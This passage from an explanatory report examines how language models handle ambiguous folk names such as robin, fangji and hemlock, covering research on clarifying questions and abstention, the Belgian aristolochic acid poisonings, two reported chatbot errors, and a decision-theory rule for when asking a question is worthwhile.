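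Wikipedia passages also helped models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones a little better. With the passages, average accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, and Sonnet's reached 67 percent. Many models mistook fewer clear questions for ambiguous ones, but the passages hardly helped with questions that were ambiguous, as Su and Cardie emphasise. None of the models that improved asked for clarification more often.

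Other studies have found signs of doubt that don't reach the user. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. These problems differ from shared names, though, and a missing number in a sum is probably easier to notice than the fact that "robin" can mean more than one species.

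The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim. These models asked for clarification far less often than they judged something ambiguous, but those judgments were not very accurate. If the models had asked every time, they would have asked many unnecessary questions.

Su and Cardie also sorted the reasons that models gave when they correctly called a question ambiguous. Compared with people, models more often gave the reason that several things share a name, and less often that the question's scope was unclear, such as whether "fighting in WWI" means a continent, a front or a single battle. If this carries over to folk names, models may flag a homonym like "robin" more often than a broad name like "duck". Failing to flag "duck" may often do little harm, because people use the word for the whole group.

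### A direction for ambiguous questions

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes ambiguity, instead of asking it. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. It mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers at each layer.

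They started with clear questions from AmbigQA and made an ambiguous partner for each one. Sometimes they removed a detail, such as the year in "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" Other times they replaced the subject with a name shared by several well-known things, which is closer to the robin problem. They kept the rest of the wording the same within each pair so that the activations would differ mainly because of the ambiguity.

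From 64 such pairs, they calculated the average activations for the ambiguous questions and for the clear ones, and subtracted one from the other:

*r* = average(ambiguous) − average(clear)

The result can be pictured as an arrow pointing from clear questions towards ambiguous ones. They scaled it to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the model's activations at one layer while the model was answering:

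new activations = old activations + *m* × *r*

A positive *m* should make the model abstain more often, and a negative *m* should make it answer more often. The test used 128 new pairs and AbstentionBench's broad definition of abstention. In some of the middle layers, changing *m* had the expected effect in both directions, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the early layers, the change often made the model's text break down into repetition.

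For example, Itai and colleagues asked, "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" The unmodified Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. After they added the arrow, it reasoned that there were several pieces of legislation and asked the user which bill they meant.

This shows that a simple change inside the model can turn an answer into a clarifying question, but it isn't strong evidence that the model had detected the ambiguity beforehand. Adding the arrow also made the model less likely to answer clear questions, so the arrow may partly represent a general tendency not to answer. Itai and colleagues also found no marked separation between the activations for ambiguous and clear questions in the middle layers.

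They calculated similar arrows for questions about fictional things, which the model can't know about, and for harmful requests, which it should refuse. They compared the arrows using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles:

| Pair of arrows | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question and missing knowledge | 0.16 |
| Ambiguous question and harmful request | 0.09 |
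| Missing knowledge and harmful request | 0.19 |

Random directions in this model typically score within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real, but it is slight. Holding back over an ambiguous name seems mostly separate from refusing a dangerous request.

Even a slight overlap can have side effects. Changing the activations along the arrow for harmful requests also changed how often the model held back on ambiguous questions, so a developer who used this method to make a model refuse less might also make it ask less. Subtracting the arrow for ambiguity hardly affected refusals of harmful requests, but it made the model hold back less when it lacked knowledge.

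The work covers only two small models, and its arrows and tests come from the same kind of question pair. The swapped-in names belong to nine types, including people, places, films and products, but no type is specifically for plants, animals or foods. The method would suit folk names well, since deleting "American" from "What colour are an American robin's eggs?" makes the question ambiguous.

### Ambiguity that depends on the model

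Tang and colleagues argue that a model can only choose between readings that it knows. They conclude that ambiguity as defined so far, by whether people found several answers to a question, is the wrong standard for deciding what a particular model should do.

Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the set of all correct answers *W*, for "world". The set *M* contains only those answers in *W* that the model can give. A question is ambiguous in the world if *W* has at least two members, and ambiguous for the model if *M* does. The model should then follow a simple rule:

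| Answers in *M* | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| None | Abstain |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Ask for clarification |

For the robin question, *W* includes blue eggs and white eggs with brown freckles. A model that knows about both should ask which robin the user means. If it knows only about the American robin, it should say the eggs are blue.

A model can silently choose one reading because it never learned the other, because it learned the other but doesn't recall it, or because it recalls the other but leaves it out of the answer. More training data about European robins would help in the first case but not in the last. Counting clarifying questions can't distinguish these cases. A test of folk names could do so by first asking about "the European robin" by its full name, much as Sedova and colleagues checked that models had learned both meanings of each company name.

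Models often don't know all the possible answers to an ambiguous question. In Su and Cardie's study, even the best model, working from memory, could answer every rewritten version of an ambiguous question in only about 22 percent of cases. Tang and colleagues found that larger models knew more of the possible answers than smaller ones, but that even the strongest fell well short of the full set. The models they tested included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, both from 2026.

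Models also leave out readings that they can answer when the question specifies them. For each of 100 hand-checked questions, Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers. Its lists included 69 percent of the answers that it could give when the question spelled out the reading. The prompt explicitly asked for alternatives, so an ordinary question might elicit even fewer.

To estimate *M*, Tang and colleagues ask a model six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it. For the robin, the question for "blue" might be "What colour are an American robin's eggs?" The model then answers that question ten times, and the original answer stays in *M* if the model gives it at least six times.

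This removes many invented alternatives, but it can't recover a reading that never appeared on the lists. A model that consistently makes the same error would also pass the check. The method worked best overall for deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain, but an existing method was better at finding GPT-5.5's full set of answers on the 100 hand-checked questions.

The study doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 asks for clarification when nobody has told it to. The rates of under 5 percent come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and current chat models may ask more or less often.

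It helps that this approach counts answers rather than referents. If someone asks whether people in Mersin use kantaron on wounds, the answer is yes for all four species with that name, so *M* has only one member and the model has no reason to ask which species they mean.

The rule works less well when a model has learned that another referent exists but can't answer the question about it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that *M* leaves out such readings. For example, a model might have learned that Australia has its own robins, but have learned the egg colour only for the American robin. *M* then has one member, so under the rule the model should answer "blue". It could instead answer that American robins' eggs are blue and that it has no information about the Australian ones, which would be more useful to someone in Sydney.

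## The harm a wrong referent can do

The poisonings linked to the herb name *fangji* include a 1990s outbreak in Belgium that destroyed the kidneys of dozens of people and did not involve AI.

### The slimming pills in Brussels

In 1992, doctors at the Erasme Hospital in Brussels treated two women whose kidneys were rapidly filling with scar tissue. Both women's kidneys had been healthy two years earlier, and both had since attended the same slimming clinic. The clinic had operated for more than 15 years without notable medical problems, but in 1990 it had added two powdered Chinese herbs to its pills, *Stephania tetrandra* and *Magnolia officinalis*.

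In *Rapidly progressive interstitial renal fibrosis in young women*, Vanherweghem, Tielemans and colleagues (1993) report that they then surveyed the city's other kidney units and found seven more women with failing kidneys, all from the same clinic. Until then, the women's doctors had considered the cause unknown. Both herbs came off the Belgian market at the end of 1992.

The doctors suspected almost at once that the pills contained the wrong plant, for reasons Vanherweghem (2002) gives in *Urémie chronique et cancer des voies urinaires secondaires à la prise d’extraits*. *Stephania tetrandra* is called *han fang ji* in Chinese, *Aristolochia fangchi* is called *guang fang ji*, and traditional Chinese medicine groups both under *fang ji*. Doctors already knew that the aristolochic acids in *Aristolochia* plants could damage kidneys. The women's illness also resembled a kidney disease from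 Balkan villages that some researchers blamed on *Aristolochia* seeds in the grain.

Proving this took several steps. The pills contained no tetrandrine, a compound found in *Stephania tetrandra*, so they could not have contained that plant. But the first test for aristolochic acids also found none, probably because the extraction method had destroyed them. Chemists later tested twelve batches of powder delivered in Belgium as *Stephania tetrandra*, and most contained aristolochic acids and no tetrandrine.

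Nortier, Muniz Martinez and colleagues (2000), in *Urothelial Carcinoma Associated with the Use of a Chinese Herb (Aristolochia Fangchi)*, examined kidney tissue from 38 of the patients and found products of aristolochic acid attached to the DNA of every one. These were still detectable up to 89 months after a patient had stopped taking the pills. Tissue from eight people with other kidney diseases had none. Promoters of Chinese herbs had blamed injections that the clinic also gave, but some of the patients had never received them.

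Doctors knew of 71 cases by January 1994 and about 100 by 1998. O'Mathúna, in *Aristolochic Acid and Renal Toxicity*, estimates that these 100 were about 5 percent of the people who took the pills, which implies that roughly 2,000 people took them. According to Vanherweghem, 70 percent of the patients known in 1998 were on dialysis or had received a transplant. Nortier and colleagues report a lower share in their own department, where 43 of 105 patients had complete kidney failure at the time of their study. The kidney failure began between 3 and 85 months after these patients stopped taking the pills.

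Aristolochic acids also cause cancer in animals, so the doctors offered patients with complete kidney failure an operation to remove their kidneys and ureters as a precaution. Of the 39 who accepted, 18 already had cancer of the urinary tract, 19 had abnormal cells that were not yet cancer, and two had normal tissue. The risk rose with the dose, with cancer in 10 of the 15 patients who had taken more than 200 grams of the herb and 8 of the 24 who had taken less.

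### Whether the name was to blame

The chemistry proves that someone supplied the wrong plant but doesn't explain why. Jadot, Declèves and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated View of Aristolochic Acid Nephropathy*, attribute the swap to the shared name, and so does Ekor (2014), in *The growing use of herbal medicines*. Nortier and colleagues call it a manufacturing error.

The supplier may have filled an order for fangji correctly by local standards, as the Moroccan seller of *bukbuka* may have done. The European Medicines Agency's *Public Statement on the risks associated with the use of herbal products* (2005) explains that traditional Chinese medicine treats *Aristolochia* species as interchangeable with some other herbs, and that traders use the common Chinese names. People in China also used *Aristolochia fangchi* as fangji in the past, according to *Differentiation between wild and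 artificial cultivated Stephaniae tetrandrae radix* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2020).

At least five species share the name. The next table combines lists from the European Medicines Agency and IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency. The fifth species comes from *Simultaneous Determination of Structurally Diverse Compounds in Different Fangchi Species by UHPLC-DAD* (Sim, Kim and colleagues, 2013). "Fangchi" is another spelling of "fangji".

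| Name | Species | Aristolochic acids |
|---|---|---|
| *Han fang ji* | *Stephania tetrandra* | None reported |
| *Guang fang ji* | *Aristolochia fangchi* | Yes |
| *Mu fang ji* | *Cocculus trilobus*, *Cocculus orbiculatus* | None reported |
| *Fangchi* | *Sinomenium acutum* | None reported |

The full names distinguish most of these plants, but the short form "fang ji" can refer to any of them. Sim and colleagues sorted 20 samples into four species by analyzing their chemistry, but customers can't do this at home.

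Other shared names have caused similar injuries. O'Mathúna describes a man in Hong Kong who wanted *Solanum lyratum*, also called *bai mao teng*. He received *Aristolochia mollissima*, which has the same name, and it damaged his kidneys. This is clearer evidence than the Belgian case that a shared name caused harm, because both the plant he wanted and the plant he received are known.

*Mu tong* can mean a species of *Clematis*, a species of *Akebia* or the toxic *Aristolochia manshuriensis*. The European Medicines Agency lists 17 cases of kidney failure in China from the toxic plant, 12 of them fatal. It also lists two cases in Britain, both in women who had taken remedies for eczema. More than 40 percent of the samples tested from products sold in Britain as *fang ji* or *mu tong* contained aristolochic acids.

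### How a chatbot could repeat the mistake

Suppose someone has a packet of dried root labeled "fang ji" and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take for sore joints. The same mistake could happen in four steps:

1. The user gives only the folk name, because they don't know that several plants share it.
2. The model silently picks *Stephania tetrandra*, which has been the official fangji in China since 2005.
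3. It accurately describes that plant, including its long use for rheumatism and its content of tetrandrine.
4. The user finds nothing odd in the answer and takes the root, which is *Aristolochia fangchi*.

Even if everything the model wrote about *Stephania tetrandra* is true, the model was wrong to apply that information to the packet, which it can't see and the user can't identify.

A wrong referent is harder to catch than an invented fact. If a model makes up a scientific name, as ChatGPT did with the hawkweeds, a search of a plant database will usually expose it. But a search for *Stephania tetrandra* finds a real medicinal plant, and reference books confirm what the model wrote about it. Links to sources could make matters worse, because a careful user who follows them will find support for the answer. A second chatbot might well give the same answer if both models learned the same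 preferred reading from similar text.

Even an expert who saw only the answer would find nothing to correct. The expert would notice the problem only by seeing the question and knowing that "fang ji" has other meanings, or by examining the root.

People may not discover the mistake from experience either. Someone who plants the wrong flower can see the error when it blooms, but kidney damage from aristolochic acids often has no obvious early symptoms, and doctors discovered many cases only through routine blood tests. If O'Mathúna's estimate is right, about 95 percent of the people who took the Belgian pills did not develop the recognised disease, so a friend's good experience would have been falsely reassuring.

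If an answer begins "Assuming this is *han fang ji*, *Stephania tetrandra*", the user can check that assumption by looking for those words on the packet or asking the shop. But this works only if the label is right. The Belgian clinic had prescribed *Stephania tetrandra* by its scientific name. If a patient had asked a chatbot about that plant, the question would have been unambiguous, and a correct answer about the plant would still have been wrong about the pills. Asking "Which fangji do you mean?" wouldn't have helped, because the patient would have given the name on the prescription. A warning that suppliers had sold a toxic plant under that name might have helped.

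Fangji may now be one of the safer names to ask a chatbot about, because doctors and regulators have written so much about the poisonings. A model trained on that text has a good chance of mentioning *Aristolochia* without being asked. The danger is probably greater with names that few people have written about. For example, a model that associated Mersin's *agu* with the edible arum but not with oleander could give instructions for cooking arum to a visitor who has oleander.

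### Two chatbot errors with other causes

The danger from chatbots is so far inferred from injuries that people caused by confusing things that share a name, and from tests in which models answered ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. Two reported chatbot errors are not direct evidence of the danger, because neither began with an ambiguous folk name.

The first involved poison hemlock. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe*, a woman photographed a plant on her property and asked ChatGPT what it was. ChatGPT identified it as carrot tops, citing its feathery leaves. It mentioned poison hemlock as a similar plant, but when she asked whether hers was hemlock, it said no, claiming that the plant lacked hollow stems with purple blotches, although the photograph showed them.

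Her friend, a YouTuber called Kristi, then tried Google Lens, which identified the plant as poison hemlock. The article contradicts itself about whether anyone ate the plant. Its opening describes a meal, but the detailed account describes a close call.

ChatGPT failed here to recognise a plant in a picture. Nobody was confused about what "carrot" or "poison hemlock" means, so asking the woman which hemlock she meant would not have helped. The mistake was also easier to catch than a wrong referent, because Google Lens gave a different answer from the same picture, and so did ChatGPT when the woman tried it again on another device. When a model silently picks a widely preferred reading, its answer is less likely to change from one attempt to the next.

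The case resembles the fangji example in that accurate advice about carrots becomes dangerous once a model has misidentified a plant as a carrot. It therefore supports the later steps of the argument, where a user relies on facts about the wrong species, but not the step where a shared name causes the mix-up.

The second case is better documented. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt (sodium chloride) in his diet with sodium bromide he had bought online. He did this for three months "after consultation with ChatGPT", according to the report as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. He arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations and the belief that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had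 bromism, a form of poisoning that doctors now rarely see.

"Sodium bromide" means one compound, so the name wasn't ambiguous. The missing context was the purpose of the question. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses but not in food, so it would have been useful to ask what the person wanted to use it for.

When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source. That is sensible advice about bromide, because a second source on eating it would probably have warned the man. It helps much less when a model silently picks the wrong plant for fangji, because a second source can confirm every fact about that plant.

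### Less serious harms

Most mistakes about folk names can't poison anyone, but they can still waste money, break a law or leave false information in a database. The next table separates harms with recorded examples from those that are only inferred:

| Harm | Caused by people | Caused by a model's choice of referent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Documented | Inferred |
| Wrong gardening, legal or conservation advice | Inferred | Inferred |
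| False entries in records | Documented | Wrong matches documented, later damage inferred |
| Loss of local meanings | Inferred | Misreadings documented, lasting loss inferred |

Gardening mistakes are probably the easiest to fix. A Scottish gardener who asks where to plant bluebells may mean harebells, which grow best in open, sunny ground. If the model gives advice for the English woodland flower instead, it will recommend shade. The harebells may do badly there, but the gardener can move them the next year.

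Legal questions can depend on the species too. Britain banned all *Aristolochia* species in 2001, so a shopkeeper who asks whether it is legal to sell fangji needs to know which plant is in the packet. Many EU countries have also restricted *Stephania* species, which include the harmless fangji, because suppliers might substitute the toxic plant, so a model's answer would need to account for the law on both.

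A wrong referent can also harm conservation. Qin and colleagues report that overcollection has left wild *Stephania tetrandra* in short supply. Someone who asks whether it is all right to gather fangji from the wild could get an answer about a different species that is still common. The collector might never discover the mistake, because one person's harvest rarely has a visible effect on a species.

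False records last longer than bad advice, and the fangji case produced some with no AI involved. Vanherweghem (1994) linked the outbreak to "Stephania tetrandra and Magnolia officinalis", the plants meant to be in the pills. Vanherweghem's 2002 review explains the swap in detail, but its table of cases still lists *Stephania tetrandra* as the cause of four French cases, next to a note that the product contained aristolochic acids. The European Medicines Agency attributes the French cases to *Aristolochia fangchi*.

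A doctor who reads the whole review will understand what happened, but a program that extracts only the table could record that *Stephania tetrandra* contains aristolochic acids and causes kidney failure. A language model could learn the same false link from the many papers that mention the plant and the disease together. It might then wrongly warn people against the harmless fangji, though this is less dangerous than telling them the toxic one is safe.

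Models have already matched names in historical records to the wrong species, for instance by identifying Württemberg's bean geese as greylag geese. Anyone who used such data to map where greylag geese once lived would get the range wrong. The wrong matches are documented, but their effect on scientific conclusions is inferred.

Models could also gradually displace the local meanings that they often misread. If a chatbot keeps taking *ti qiu* to mean football, people in Singapore who mean the drink may start typing "Milo" instead. Less online text would then use *ti qiu* for the drink, and later models would be less likely to learn that meaning. Each step is plausible, but the dialect tests measured only the misreadings, not any change in how people speak or write.

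Losing a meaning isn't always bad. China deliberately narrowed the word "fangji" by making *Stephania tetrandra* the official fangji, which probably made the name safer. But in older books and on the labels of old packets, "fangji" can still mean the toxic plant.

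## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Mistaking one kind of robin for another does almost no harm, but mistaking one herb called fangji for another can destroy someone's kidneys. A model that asked "Which one do you mean?" equally often in both cases would ask too much about robins or too little about fangji. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, whether to ask depends on the chance of a mistake, the harm it would do and the trouble of asking.

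### The decision rule

A model should ask a clarifying question if:

expected loss now − expected loss after the reply > cost of asking

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. For each answer it could give, the model multiplies the probability of each referent by the loss from giving that answer to someone who meant that referent, then adds up the results. The best available answer is the one with the lowest total, and that total is the expected loss of answering now.

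The expected loss after the reply is an average over the replies the user might send, weighted by how likely each one is. For each possible reply, the model updates its probabilities, picks the best answer again and calculates the loss. The average is zero if users always reply correctly and the model has a right answer for every referent.

Asking a clarifying question takes the user's time and patience, so it also has a loss, measured in the same units as the loss from a wrong answer. In the examples below, which use invented numbers, a wrong answer about a robin's eggs has a loss of 1 and a question has a loss of 0.1, so ten questions are as bad as one wrong answer.

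The difference on the left of the rule is called the *value of information*. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decision theorists of the 1960s. Apart from the time and effort it takes, a question can't make the expected result worse, because a model that learns nothing useful from the reply can still give the answer it would have given without asking.

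### Robin eggs and hemlock tea

Suppose someone asks what colour a robin's eggs are, and the probability is 0.95 that they mean the American robin and 0.05 that they mean the European one. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 in either case, so answering "blue" has an expected loss of 0.05. A clarifying question, if the user replied correctly, would remove that loss, but this is less than the loss of 0.1 from asking. The model should answer "blue" and say that it assumes the American robin, so that the one user in twenty who meant the other bird can see the mistake.

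Suppose someone asks, "Is hemlock tea safe?" In North America, "hemlock" can mean either a conifer whose needles people brew as tea or poison hemlock, the herb that ChatGPT mistook for carrot tops. The probabilities are the same as for the robins, 0.95 for the conifer and 0.05 for the herb, but the losses differ. Reassuring someone who has the herb could kill them, so it has a loss of 100. If someone who has the conifer is warned, they only miss a cup of tea, so the warning has a loss of 1.

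| Response | Loss if it is the conifer | Loss if it is the herb | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Warn | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The user most probably means the conifer, but answering on that assumption is the worst of the three options. The best answer without asking is a warning, which has an expected loss of 0.95. A correct reply to a clarifying question would remove that loss, which is more than nine times the loss from asking.

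With these losses, asking about the robin is worthwhile only if the probability of the less likely bird exceeds 1 in 10. Asking about hemlock is worthwhile if the probability of the herb exceeds 1 in 1,000, unless the herb is so likely that a warning is nearly always right.

The result doesn't depend much on how bad a poisoning is. If a poisoning had a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, warning everyone would still have an expected loss of 0.95, and asking would still be better. The loss from an unnecessary warning matters more. If that were 0.1 instead of 1, warning everyone would have an expected loss of 0.095, slightly less than that of asking, so the model should warn. People who disagree about whether models should warn freely about wild plants or ask first may therefore disagree mainly about how annoying an unnecessary warning is.

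The rule also requires reasonably accurate probabilities. With a less famous poison than hemlock, a model might put the chance that the name refers to the toxic plant at 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 20. The expected loss from reassuring the user would then seem to be only 0.05, so the model would do it without asking. A model can make this error when it bases its preferred reading on how much people have written about each plant.

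### Questions that users can answer

Both calculations assume the user replies correctly, but someone who gathered a plant may not know which one they have. Suppose everyone with the conifer answers correctly, but one in ten people with the herb believes theirs is the conifer. The expected loss after the reply is then 0.5 instead of zero, and the question is worth 0.45, which is still enough to justify asking it.

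If one in five users answers the clarifying question wrongly, asking it doesn't help, because the model should still warn those who answer "the conifer". Warning them has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 1 for reassuring them. The break-even error rate is about 17 percent.

A model can make fewer errors by asking what the plant looks like. If it asks a user who mentions hemlock, "Do you mean the conifer or the herb?", the user can sincerely answer "the conifer" and still have picked the herb, and the danger depends on which plant they picked. The model could instead ask, "Did it come from a tree with short, flat needles, or from a plant with soft, feathery leaves?" People can answer this by looking, even if they have never heard that there are two hemlocks.

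Users can sometimes answer a question about place more easily than one about a plant's features. Someone who asks about *brahmi* may not know that the name refers to different plants in Kerala and northern India, but they probably know where they bought it or who taught them the word. For names learned in childhood, such as "yam", asking where the user learned the word can be more useful than asking where they live now.

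For a packet of powdered fangji, there may be no useful question to ask, because the user can't see leaves or flowers and the label may be wrong. If no likely reply would change the best answer, the model should give its warning straight away.

A user who gets only a clarifying question may never reply. Someone who asks about hemlock tea, for example, could close the chat and drink it. When a name could refer to something dangerous, the best response is often a provisional answer followed by a question in the same message: "Don't drink it yet, because one plant called hemlock is deadly. Does yours have needles or feathery leaves?"

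### Stating an assumption or listing the readings

A stated assumption also lets users correct the model, but only those it misread have to reply. In the robin example, a clarifying question takes 0.1 units of effort from every user. If the model answers "Assuming you mean the American robin, they are blue", only one user in twenty needs to write back. If a correction takes as much effort as answering a question, the average effort is 0.005 units per user.

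Stating an assumption would cause less loss than asking a question, however likely a misreading was, if every misread user noticed the assumption and corrected it in time. The argument for asking depends on the users who don't. If 2 percent of users who meant poison hemlock overlooked the words "assuming you mean the conifer", the average loss would rise by 0.1, as much as if the model asked everyone.

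Listing the readings avoids the need for a correction, because the user can find the line that applies. The main drawbacks are extra reading and the risk that the user picks the wrong line. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to respond this way, giving up to five interpretations of a request with a separate answer under each. They rewarded it for covering the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for avoiding extra answers when a question was clear.

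One test uses questions about a short passage. In one example, the passage lists the states that held power in Silesia, and the user asks about Bohemia's rule and then "What other state ruled it?" The user could mean the state before Bohemia, the one after it, or the one that ruled in the 14th century. The trained model, which has 4 billion parameters, covered 78 percent of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and found all of them for 61 percent of the questions. A model with 235 billion parameters that was only instructed to do the same covered 66 percent of the answers and found all of them for 50 percent of the questions.

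Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. They measured how closely the answers matched the reference answers in meaning. Listing scored 83.0 and ACT scored 75.1, even though ACT could use the replies of a simulated user.

ACT used an older base model, so this comparison of listing with asking isn't clean. Saparina and Lapata also tried alternatives within their approach, including clarifying questions, and none did better than listing. But a list gets credit for containing the right answer, and the score doesn't include the effort of reading the other answers.

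When a question was clear, the model's response contained the right answer about 91 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of the answers it gave were right, so users would often have to read past interpretations they didn't intend. The problem was smaller in a test where the model wrote database queries for requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", in which the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In that test, 75 percent of the answers to clear requests were right.

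Three people judged that the interpretation fitted the answer beneath it in about 90 percent of cases. They accepted wrong answers as long as the interpretation explained them, because users can more easily reject a wrong answer that is labelled. This also helps with folk names, since a reader in Leeds can ignore a false claim about the American robin's eggs if it is labelled as being about that bird.

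Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. For two hemlocks, a list with recognisable features may work as well as a question. They also suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more than five readings. That would include ginseng, a name used to sell at least 26 plants, though it is more useful to ask what the product label lists than which species the user means.

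### Agents that calculate the value of a question

A model could follow a simpler policy than the decision rule and ask whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, but it would then ask about both the robin and hemlock questions or neither. Researchers often measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one referent is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The two questions have the same odds, 0.95 to 0.05, so both have an entropy of about 0.29 bits.

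Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system, REVOIR, that estimates the value of a question instead. It works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It writes possible answers and clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the user's replies, updates its scores and rates the answer it would then be able to give.
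3. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the cost, and otherwise answers.

They tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from AmbigNQ, which Min and colleagues built for the AmbigQA task. One language model played a user with a particular meaning in mind, and another judged how correct the final answer was. REVOIR gave more correct answers than models that had only reasoned in text about whether to ask. The policy based on entropy, and another that chose the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most, were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini these two policies asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

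The gain over those two policies therefore came mostly from asking fewer questions. How much that matters depends on how much users dislike questions, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each clarification from the correctness score. In this comparison, which used a small Llama model, REVOIR scored higher than every other method once the penalty exceeded 0.8 percent of the value of a perfect answer. That threshold is very low, since a question in the robin example is penalized 10 percent as much as a wrong answer.

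In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer and let the system try again. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. This supports stating assumptions, because a system that accounts for easy corrections can often skip the question.

More reasoning did not replace the calculation. With its reasoning effort set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions, and its accuracy didn't consistently improve. The model seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider what the user meant. AbstentionBench similarly found that training models in step-by-step reasoning made them less likely to abstain from answering.

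The second set of tests used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about things like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage points, but only with the examples. Without them, it roughly matched that policy while asking one-eleventh as many questions. These tests are only loosely relevant to folk names, because a preference about milk is more like a missing detail than a name shared by several things.

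Nobody seems to have tested a system like REVOIR on folk names. It would have a weakness there because its calculation includes only the meanings that the model proposes. If a model lists two uses of oleander for the Mersin name *agu* but omits the edible arum, every simulated reply will be about oleander and asking will seem to have no value. REVOIR can help a model that would otherwise ignore one of the plants, but only if the model has learned about both.

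### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the rules in the February 2025 version. This was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the document. According to the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), context can override a guideline without an explicit instruction from the user.

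The October 2025 version also tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. The reasoning resembles the decision rule, since deleting files does much more damage than tidying icons in the wrong order.

OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five core values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance on ambiguous requests as covering all the bases if possible, and seeking clarification or offering safer alternatives as needed. For folk names, that amounts to listing the possible referents, then asking which one the user means if needed.

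*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new part of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A model with a stored memory of a user's garden in Leeds could therefore take "robin" to mean the European robin without asking. Mowshowitz adds that models should not overgeneralise from such context or let it override the details of a request, which would matter if the same user wrote about a robin they had seen in Ohio.

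"As needed" still leaves the model to decide when a question is worth asking. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. According to his comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character more than rules, so it presumably relies even more on the model's judgment.

Written rules are also weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Those statements cover all kinds of behaviour, but Su and Cardie measured very low rates of clarifying questions, which suggests that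 the 2025 guideline described what models were meant to do more than what they usually did.

### The case against asking often

A clarifying question delays every user who gets one, but it helps only those who would otherwise have got an answer about the wrong referent. When two referents have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, nineteen users in twenty have to confirm the more likely one before they get the fact they asked for.

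The proportion of useful clarifying questions would be even lower if models asked one whenever a user's question seemed ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4o called 80 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62 percent of the clear ones. Suppose one in twenty of users' questions to a chatbot is really ambiguous. If a model asked for clarification whenever GPT-4o would judge a question ambiguous, it would do so for 63 percent of questions, and only about 6 percent of its requests would concern a real ambiguity. The study's prompt may have inflated these rates, but even a much lower rate of unnecessary questions would be tiresome.

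Many of the clarifying questions would be poor, as about half of those from an early version of ChatGPT were in CLAMBER. A question that helps half the time is worth roughly half as much as one that always helps, but it takes the user just as long to answer.

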